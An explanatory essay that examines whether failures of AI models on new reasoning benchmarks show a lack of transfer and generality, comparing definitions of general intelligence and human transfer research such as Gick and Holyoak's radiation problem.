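# Does general intelligence imply transfer between reasoning tasks, and what do failures on new benchmarks show?

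## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that does as well as people, or better, at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other definitions differ on what "general" requires, but people in the debate often expect a general system to carry its reasoning over from tasks it has mastered to tasks it has not met. Psychologists call this transfer. Researchers keep publishing new tests on which the best AI models do badly, at least at first, and some writers take the low scores as evidence that the models do not transfer their reasoning and so are not general. Judging that claim requires care, because "general", "transfer" and "keep failing" can each mean several things.

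### The argument

In its barest form the argument has four steps:

1. A general intelligence would transfer its reasoning to new tasks.
2. Current models keep failing new benchmarks.
3. So current models do not transfer their reasoning.
4. So current models are not general.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay from 2025, gives a clear real-life example. It tested leading models of the time on a sliding-tile puzzle, simple coaching instructions and collaborative story writing. In the puzzle, pieces vanished from the board between moves. In a story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, and later in the scene touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. The essay expects a little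 training to fix every one of these failures, but objects that the models should not need it. It argues that they must already have seen plenty of similar material, and that if this did not carry over to tasks this easy, it would hardly carry over to the novelty that an AGI has to cope with.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from 2024, makes much the same inference from planning puzzles that people find fairly easy, though its author later leaned towards thinking that the models can reason generally. The same worry still motivates new tests such as *General365* (2026), which researchers at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Meituan built to test whether the reasoning that models show in maths and physics extends to problems that need only school-level knowledge.

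Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3, so the disagreement is over step 1, step 2 and the inference from step 2 to step 3.

Step 1 depends on what the word "general" implies, so comparing definitions tests it. Psychological evidence on how far people transfer what they learn also tests it, since it would be odd to set a standard for general intelligence that people fail. Step 2 is a claim about what has happened, and the history of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles is the fullest record to check it against, alongside experiments with altered and elementary questions. The direct test of step 3 is to train a model on one task and see whether it improves on another. Correlations between scores on different benchmarks are less direct evidence. Inferring step 3 from a failure alone also requires checking that neither the test nor the choice of questions was at fault. Step 4 then depends on how far a given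 failure should shift one's opinion.

### Models and tests

A large language model is an AI model that learns from a very large amount of text to do language tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarising. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in response to examples. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly the model's internal units connect. Developers begin with pre-training, which gives the model broad knowledge from a very large and varied body of material, and then refine the model in post-training.

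Reinforcement learning is a post-training method that rewards a model for outputs the developer wants and penalises it for others. Where a program can check the answer, as in maths or computer code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Developers can produce checkable problems in bulk, but sceptics suspect that the skill a model gains from them does not transfer to other kinds of problem.

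A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it gives a final answer. Bengio and colleagues compare models with and without these steps on a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The model without them answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer line by line. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the bean.

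Researchers call a benchmark saturated when methods score so high on it that it no longer separates a good method from a better one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how this happened to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that researchers used for some years to test new methods. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly. Saturation is one reason new benchmarks keep appearing.

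A private test set is a set of questions that a benchmark's makers keep unpublished so that no developer can train a model on them, deliberately or accidentally. This matters because a score is a sound estimate of how a model would do on new questions of the same kind only if the test questions are independent of the model.

The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what information the model receives and retains, and what tools it can use. One harness might let a model run code and keep notes, while another gives it only the question and accepts its first reply. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, further distinguishes the software that runs and grades the test from the software that lets the model act. The guide's main lesson for reading scores is that a test of an AI agent evaluates the model and harness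 together.

### Transfer and generality

Transfer is improvement on one task that results from having learned another. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of a driver who learns to handle a truck more quickly because she already drives a car. (They also count cases where earlier learning does harm, as when language learners carry over the word order of their native tongue. They call this negative transfer.)

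Near transfer is transfer to a task that closely resembles the learned one, and far transfer is transfer to a task that shares only abstract structure with it. Using car-driving skills to drive a truck is near transfer, while applying the chess principle "take control of the center" to politics is far transfer. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer.

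There is no standard measure of this distance. Perkins and Salomon warn that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions, and their hardest case is a pair of puzzles with the same logic. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves rings of different sizes between three pegs. In the other puzzle, three monsters pass crystal globes to one another under equivalent rules. Perkins and Salomon leave open whether transfer between the two is near or far. By the definition above it is far, because the puzzles share only their abstract structure. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) replaces the single distance with nine separate dimensions, and attributes much of the long disagreement over far transfer to researchers comparing unlike cases. Anyone who says that models "fail at far transfer" therefore needs to specify in which respects the transfer is far.

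Transfer is the difference between a model's scores on one kind of task before and after training on another. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of logic puzzles before its developer trains it on algebra and 35% afterwards, with nothing else changed. The model still fails most of the puzzles, but transfer has occurred, because the algebra training raised its score by 30 points. A low score on a new benchmark therefore can't show by itself that transfer was absent, since there is no earlier score to compare it with. High scores aren't sufficient evidence of transfer either, because the developer may have trained the model on that kind of task.

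Generality is how evenly a system's ability is spread over many kinds of task, which is distinct from how high that ability is. A system that scores 50% on every kind of test is more general than one that scores 95% on maths and 20% on planning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treats generality as a matter of degree, which the yes-or-no wording of the four steps hides. It is much easier to support the conclusion that a system transfers less widely than people do than the conclusion that it does not transfer.

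### What can come between an ability and a score

A capability gap is an ability the system lacks, as opposed to one it has but did not show under the conditions of the test. The sliding-tile puzzle in the 2025 essay shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. When the writer gave Claude 3.7 only the puzzle, the model made illegal moves. When the writer first asked how to approach such puzzles in general and then gave it the same position, the model wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. It evidently had the method but lacked the tendency to use it unprompted. Whether that counts as a capability gap depends on which ability the test was meant to measure.

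Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If someone posts a maths benchmark with its answers on a web forum, and a developer later trains a model on that forum's text, the model may reproduce the answers without working them out. Because contamination inflates scores, it is mainly a reason to doubt a model's successes. A model's performance may also seem to collapse on a new benchmark partly because its score on the old one was too high.

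Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can fail to measure the phenomenon well if either the task or the metric is a poor fit. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it is therefore poor evidence of ability on problems with larger numbers.

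Researchers can't measure an ability like reasoning directly, the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual indirect check, in which benchmarks for the same ability should agree with one another and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others.

When a model does well on old benchmarks and badly on a new one, the new benchmark could be testing something other than reasoning, or the old ones could be. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which sets models tasks in invented languages, considers both explanations and finds it more plausible that at least some of the established benchmarks never measured what they were meant to. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions ARC-AGI, a test that sceptics often cite, objecting that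 nobody has presented evidence that scores on it correlate with the fluid intelligence it is meant to measure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka have a compact formula for what is going on here:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Measurements of a set of models support an inference only when combined with assumptions. The inference "these models do not transfer" requires many. The questions must require reasoning, and the evaluation harness must not have limited the models' performance. The models must also have already mastered the relevant reasoning on other tasks, because a model cannot fail to transfer a skill it never had.

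### Three meanings of "persistent failure"

Step 2 contains the word "keep", and people use it for three different patterns. The examples that follow are invented.

Models may remain unable to solve one benchmark. Suppose researchers publish two hundred knot puzzles in 2023, and in 2026 the best model still solves only one in ten. The natural conclusion is only that either the models lack something that knot puzzles require or the test has a fault that no model could get past. Because the failure has persisted through three years of better models, it is less likely to be a temporary weakness, but it isn't evidence about tasks other than knots. One new model that solves the puzzles would refute the conclusion.

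Now suppose that models solve the knot puzzles within a year. Researchers then release a timetabling test, which models fail at launch and solve a year later, and then a map-reading test with the same history. This supports the conclusion that, at each launch, researchers could still find tasks that models could not yet do. It is not evidence of a lasting gap, because every gap closed. A sceptic will say that developers trained for each test in turn and that nothing carried over to the next. But the same history would appear if ability had grown broadly while test makers moved on to whatever was still hard, since few people would publish a benchmark that models already pass. Failures at launch alone cannot show which account is right.

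In the last pattern, successive models make the same kind of error on different benchmarks. For example, one model loses track of which strand of the knot lies on top. Its successor solves the knots but schedules one teacher in two classrooms at the same hour. The next model gets the timetables right but, on the map test, has a traveller leave a town she has not reached. Of the three patterns, this one bears most closely on transfer, because whatever fixed the error on one test did not prevent it on the next. However, it depends on someone's judgment that these errors are all of one kind, and any two errors can be made to match if the description is loose enough.

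The 2025 essay relies on recurring errors, and its writer groups the wandering pocket object and the vanishing puzzle pieces together as a failure of spatial reasoning. The writer said in advance that even if future models passed every test in the essay, this would not change the writer's mind. That position is reasonable because a claim about recurring errors stands as long as new errors of the same sort appear elsewhere, whereas a claim about one unsolved benchmark would be refuted once a model passed it. Some other evidence must still be able to count against the claim, and the writer gives an example. If generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it once did, the writer would grow more confident that the approach could reach AGI.

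### The order of the judgment

Someone who meets the argument, with a particular failed benchmark attached, can take it in this order:

1. Settle which definition of general intelligence is in play and what it predicts about transfer. On some definitions a failure to transfer may count for little.
2. Find out how far people carry reasoning from one task to another, so as not to hold models to a standard that people miss.
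3. Look at experiments that train a model on one task and test it on another.
4. See whether scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and whether a common factor, a single statistical dimension behind much of that correlation, says anything about transfer.
5. Check whether the failure belongs to the model or to the test, harness included.
6. Allow for how the benchmark's makers chose their questions, especially if they kept the ones that models got wrong.
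7. Compare the failure with what models do on altered versions of familiar problems and on elementary ones, where a lack of expert knowledge is a poor excuse.
8. Follow one family of benchmarks over several years. ARC-AGI, with a record from 2019 to 2026, is the obvious choice.
9. Estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the failure would be if models lacked transfer than if they had it, and change one's mind by that much.

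## What each definition of general intelligence predicts about transfer

Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is, and whether a system has it can depend on the definition alone. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Checked against several kinds of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance and failed under those based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns. Aguilera Briones was the only person who chose and scored the definitions, so another reader might grade some of them differently.

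Step 1 of the argument, that a general intelligence would transfer its reasoning, depends on whether "general" describes the abilities a system has or the way it acquires them. If "general" only means that a system can do many kinds of task, it doesn't imply transfer. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that holds a good reply to anything a person could type. The table would pass any written test, though Maudlin thinks no one would call it intelligent. It would also have no transfer, because adding a million entries about algebra would not improve any entry about geometry. Real models aren't look-up tables, but the example shows that a system can do many kinds of task without transfer between them.

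### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychology and settled on a short one of their own: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any computable game, problem or situation that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The agent's goal is to collect reward. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

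Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so performance in simple environments makes up most of the score.

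Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does very badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up some regularity in almost any environment, while Deep Blue picks up none outside chess. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play formidably, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

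The formula scores each environment separately, and the agent starts each one with no history. The score therefore reflects learning within an environment but not transfer from one environment to another. Transfer counts only indirectly, when a single environment consists of two tasks in a row. If the tasks share structure, a shorter program can describe the pair, which gives the pair more weight. An agent would have to exploit the shared structure in such pairs to get a very high score, but might not need to for a middling one.

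Very few benchmark failures would matter under this definition. Total failure in an environment that takes 30 bits to describe lowers the score by at most 2^−30, or about one part in a billion, and any realistic set of exam questions takes far more than 30 bits. Only failures to exploit simple patterns count, such as failing to alternate between two buttons in a game that rewards switching.

The definition has well-known problems. No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a system's true score. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program lengths. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as the reason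 for giving simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill by writing the solution into the program or supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years of practice. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win. The system could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

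Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. To define the other terms, he writes H(a) for the length of the shortest program that produces a, and H(a|b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work from. If S is the shortest program that solves a task well enough, then:

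- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start: (H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S).
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. Each step of practice contributes H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data), and the total is again a fraction of H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples: H(S | practice solution) / H(S).

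He illustrates the last quantity with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both points is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled −0.1 correctly. So a task can require a learner to do more than find the shortest rule that fits its training examples.

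The same idea gives a distance between tasks. The generalisation difficulty from task 1 to task 2 is H(S₂|S₁) / H(S₂). Suppose the shortest solution to the second task is 1,000 bits long. If someone who has the first solution needs only another 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.1, and if they need 950, it is 0.95. In principle this is the measure of distance that Perkins and Salomon found missing from discussions of near and far transfer, although it ignores surface appearance. The Tower of Hanoi and the monsters and globes puzzle would be close together, since a short program could translate one into the other. In practice nobody can compute H. The formula also compares the shortest solutions, but a model may have learned the first task by a longer method that contains nothing useful for the second.

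Chollet also sorts generalisation by how new the situation is:

- Local generalisation is handling new examples of a known task, as when a program trained on labelled photos of cats and dogs sorts photos it has not seen.
- Broad generalisation is handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
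- Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, which is close to the definition of far transfer.

A puzzle can be new to a system but not to its developer, who may have studied it and built in a method for solving it. The system's success is then partly due to the developer. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

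This definition implies that an intelligent system should learn new tasks quickly. That is a stronger prediction than breadth supports, but it still isn't quite a prediction of transfer. In the basic version of Chollet's formalism, the system starts every task with only its built-in priors, so it could score well by learning each task quickly from scratch. He notes that the definitions extend to systems that keep learning across tasks. If a pre-trained language model brings useful knowledge to a new task, that knowledge counts as part of its priors, and its success is weaker evidence of intelligence.

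By Chollet's definition, a system is less intelligent if it learns more slowly than another learner with the same priors and practice. A model that fails a new kind of puzzle on its first attempt, with no examples to learn from, has not yet failed his test. No single result can establish whether a system is general, because he treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within a chosen scope.

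### Consistency up to a level of difficulty

A system can be good at hard things without being general, and it can be general without being good at anything hard, like an assistant that reliably does a wide range of simple chores. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. They first plot the proportion of problems a system solves, ψ(h), against the problems' difficulty, h. Capability is the area under that curve:

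Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread of the curve that plots a system's success against task difficulty. The spread is small when success drops abruptly as difficulty rises, so generality is highest when a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first gets some marks on every task, and the second fails two of them completely. They regard the second as more general, even though the first has more even scores across tasks (a variance of 0.016 against 0.203), because the second is reliable on easy questions and fails on hard ones. The first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets everything wrong in one hidden category of question.

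Generality in this sense can apply within a single kind of task, so it doesn't require even performance across different kinds. On 25 problems that involved continuing a series of letters, for example, one person had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program.

The measure predicts nothing about transfer when it is applied to skills a system already has. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that it could also apply to the potential to learn, but their experiments cover only existing skills. A system's generality falls when it fails easy problems but solves harder ones, so the result depends heavily on where the difficulty ratings come from. If they come from how often people succeed, a model that proves theorems but miscounts the letters in a word is seriously lacking in generality. If they come from how often AI models succeed, a question that most models miss is hard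 by definition, and missing it lowers a model's generality only slightly.

### A profile of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for long-term memory storage. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed only those two models, so these totals should not be taken as scores for newer models.

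Two of the ten abilities are closely related to transfer. On-the-spot reasoning covers problems a person cannot solve from habit alone, and one part of it requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each guess. Long-term memory storage covers learning new information and keeping it. The tests for these abilities don't compare performance on one task before and after learning another, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence of transfer.

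Complete failure at on-the-spot reasoning would lower a system's score by only 10 points, but it would still disqualify the system as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that term for a score of 100%. Failure on a benchmark of specialist questions would affect neither the score nor whether the system qualifies as AGI, because most well-educated adults would fail it too.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that averaging lets strengths hide weaknesses. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

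AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score can lower sharply. At p = 0 the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, which lies between the two. Averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, the ordinary average in Fourati's version of the data, to 24%. Much of the drop comes from the zero for memory storage, which Fourati replaces with one millionth of a percentage point because the calculation doesn't work with a zero. A different tiny number would give a different result, so the direction of the change is more informative than the 24%.

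### Two systems with the same average

These definitions can diverge widely. Suppose two systems take a test with four kinds of task: number patterns, word puzzles, route planning and scheduling. The even system scores 60% on each. The uneven system scores 95%, 95%, 40% and 10%, which also averages 60%.

For universal intelligence, suppose these four are the only environments and their descriptions are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. For the measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, suppose they also increase in difficulty by equal steps, in the same order. Complexity and difficulty differ, but using the same order for both keeps the example short. The last column reverses the uneven system's scores, so that the system does best on the hardest tasks.

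| Measure | Even system | Uneven, best on easy tasks | Uneven, best on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 60% | 44% | 44% |
| Harmonic mean | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| Universal intelligence | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Capability (area under the curve) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Generality (compactness of the curve) | middle | highest | lowest |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | unknown | unknown | unknown |

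The ordinary average, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, can't distinguish the even system from the uneven one. Fourati's averages rank the even system higher. Universal intelligence and the 2021 measure of generality can rank either system higher, depending on what the uneven system is good at.

The last row depends on how efficiently each system learns a new task, which a table of scores doesn't show. Suppose both systems start to learn to read knitting patterns, and both know equally little about them. After 20 practice examples, the even system has improved from 5% to 10%, and the uneven one from 5% to 70%. The uneven system is far more efficient at learning this task, but the even system could just as easily have been the faster learner with the same scores in the rest of the table.

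### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem sets a limit that applies to every definition. As Chollet summarises it, the theorem shows that any two algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. An algorithm can beat chance only if it suits the problems it is given.

An example with four boxes shows why. Each box holds a red or a blue ball, so there are 16 possible arrangements. A learner opens three boxes and guesses the colour in the fourth. Whatever it has seen, two arrangements remain possible, one with red in the last box and one with blue. If all 16 arrangements count equally, every way of guessing is right half the time, so guessing the more common colour works no better than guessing the rarer one.

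Now suppose the learner sees all of one row and then guesses the contents of a second. If every combination of two rows is equally likely, the first row gives no information about the second, so no learner can transfer anything. If the second row is always the first in reverse, a learner whose assumptions allow for reversal can get the second row completely right. Transfer therefore requires tasks that share structure and a learner whose assumptions fit that structure.

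The theorem rules out a system that transfers between any two conceivable tasks, so if "general" meant that, nothing could be general, including people. The theorem still allows wide transfer among the tasks people care about, because those tasks are far from a random sample of all possible problems. They take place in one physical world, and many involve the same objects, quantities, causes and languages. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, though critics of the measure question that assumption.

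The theorem also doesn't explain particular failures. If a model has mastered railway timetables but cannot read a bus timetable, something else must explain the failure, because the two tasks plainly share structure.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and we only think of ourselves as general. For example, he said people are bad at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

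Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

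Much of the disagreement is over scope. LeCun is right that people are specialised compared with the range of all possible tasks, and Hassabis is right that they are very general compared with the range of tasks their ancestors faced. Chollet had already argued for both points in 2019. One of his examples is that people are very good at finding the shortest path through a few points, but when asked for the longest path, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

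Neither position settles whether a general system would transfer learning between tasks. Hassabis's criterion is the ability to learn anything eventually, and a system could meet it by learning every task separately from scratch, even if that took enormous resources. In his reply, he did not claim that AGI had arrived, and Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he described current systems as "nowhere near" it. LeCun has since proposed on LinkedIn that real intelligence shows when one solves new problems without prior training, as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. This criterion is stricter than Chollet's because failing a new problem on the first attempt counts against a system.

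### The claim that AI already has general intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance within each (depth).

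They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is already more than anyone asks of a person. They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task or a human-like way of thinking.

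Unlike Chollet, they also deny that general intelligence requires efficient learning. According to Daily Nous, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the faster learner, and the argument about new benchmarks is about unfamiliar tasks. In the comments on the same article, Elisa Freschi argues that an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data a model needs.

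In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) reply that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, including transfer to novel situations, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the term. They compare benchmark success to an old experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do so even with photographs they had never seen. In Chollet's terms this is local generalisation, and it tells us little about whether the pigeons could reason about anything else.

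If AGI means what they say it originally meant, step 1 is true by definition. However, the work by Legg and Hutter that they cite for the original standard only partly supports their history. Legg and Hutter stress adaptation to new situations, but their formula does not score transfer between environments separately.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that behaviour cannot show whether a language model is intelligent, because its known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, already explains what it does without any appeal to intelligence. If so, neither passing nor failing a benchmark is relevant evidence. Bergen disputes the premise that the mechanism explains the behaviour, telling Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, faults the question itself because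 human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

Step 1 is therefore true on some definitions and unsupported on others. Anyone who uses a failed benchmark to argue that a system is not general should be able to say which definition in this table they are using.

| Definition | Prediction about transfer | Failure that would refute generality, or count against it |
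|---|---|---|
| Success across environments, weighted by simplicity (Legg and Hutter) | Learning within each environment; transfer only where a simple environment contains related tasks | Missing simple patterns in many simple environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Quick learning of new tasks, with or without help from earlier ones | Needing much more practice than a learner with the same priors, on tasks new to both system and developers |
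| Consistency up to a level of difficulty (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | None, when applied to existing skills | Missing easy tasks while solving harder ones |
| Profile of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None directly, though a full score requires solving some novel problems | Falling short of a well-educated adult in any of the ten abilities |
| Breadth and depth (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | None | Weakness across many domains that ordinary people manage; one failed benchmark is not enough |
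| Flexible competence under novelty (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) | Transfer across domains without tuning for each task | Repeated failure to apply mastered reasoning to new tasks that share its structure |

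## How far people carry reasoning from one task to another

A general system should transfer its reasoning between tasks under some of these definitions, and people are the usual example of general intelligence. Psychologists have been measuring transfer in people since 1901 and have mostly found less than teachers hoped for.

### Identical elements

Around 1900, many teachers believed that a hard subject such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested the underlying idea on much simpler skills. Participants guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they took a second test on rectangles and other shapes. All but one had improved more on figures shaped like the training rectangles than on other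 shapes.

Skill did not even spread smoothly from one size to the next. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, some jumps like this would happen by chance, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that chance could not plausibly explain them in four of the six records they checked.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks contain identical elements. Someone who remembers what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can compare a circle with it, and someone who has learned that they usually underestimate areas can correct for that with any shape. The evidence was thin, since the study had only six participants and the tasks involved little reasoning. The theory also doesn't specify what counts as an element. The Tower of Hanoi and the monsters-and-globes puzzle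 have the same logical structure, but this helps only people who notice it.

### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied whether people notice that a solution they already know applies to a new problem. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

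Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. The story has the same structure as the medical problem but almost nothing else in common with it, so this tests far transfer. The results below come from three of the five experiments and include some incomplete versions of the solution.

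| What students had before the medical problem | Students | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story to reread, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories memorised, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Only the relevant story memorised, no hint | 17 | 41% |

The hint was only that one of the stories might help. Students with and without the hint recalled about the same amount of the story, so forgetting can't explain the hint's effect. Of the three students who succeeded without a hint after memorising three stories, two had incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Gick and Holyoak therefore suspected that only one student in 15 had noticed and used the analogy.

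Students who worked out the first solution themselves also often failed to transfer it. In another experiment, 22 of 45 students thought of dividing the army, but only nine of those 22 went on to divide the rays, even though the instructions suggested using the first problem as a source of hints.

Some of these groups were very small, but the main pattern has held up. Pedone (2001) reports that in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% solved it with a very dissimilar story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped. Most people could use the analogy, but few thought of it unprompted. Similarly, Claude 3.7 solved the sliding-tile puzzle in the 2025 essay only after being asked a general question about how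 to approach such puzzles.

### The Wason selection task

Peter Wason's selection task tests whether people apply the same logic to different content. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its other side. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students answered correctly, and 46% chose A and 4.

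In another version of the task, the cards represent people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. The correct answer is to check the beer drinker and the underage person. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, 75% of participants solved a similar version, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

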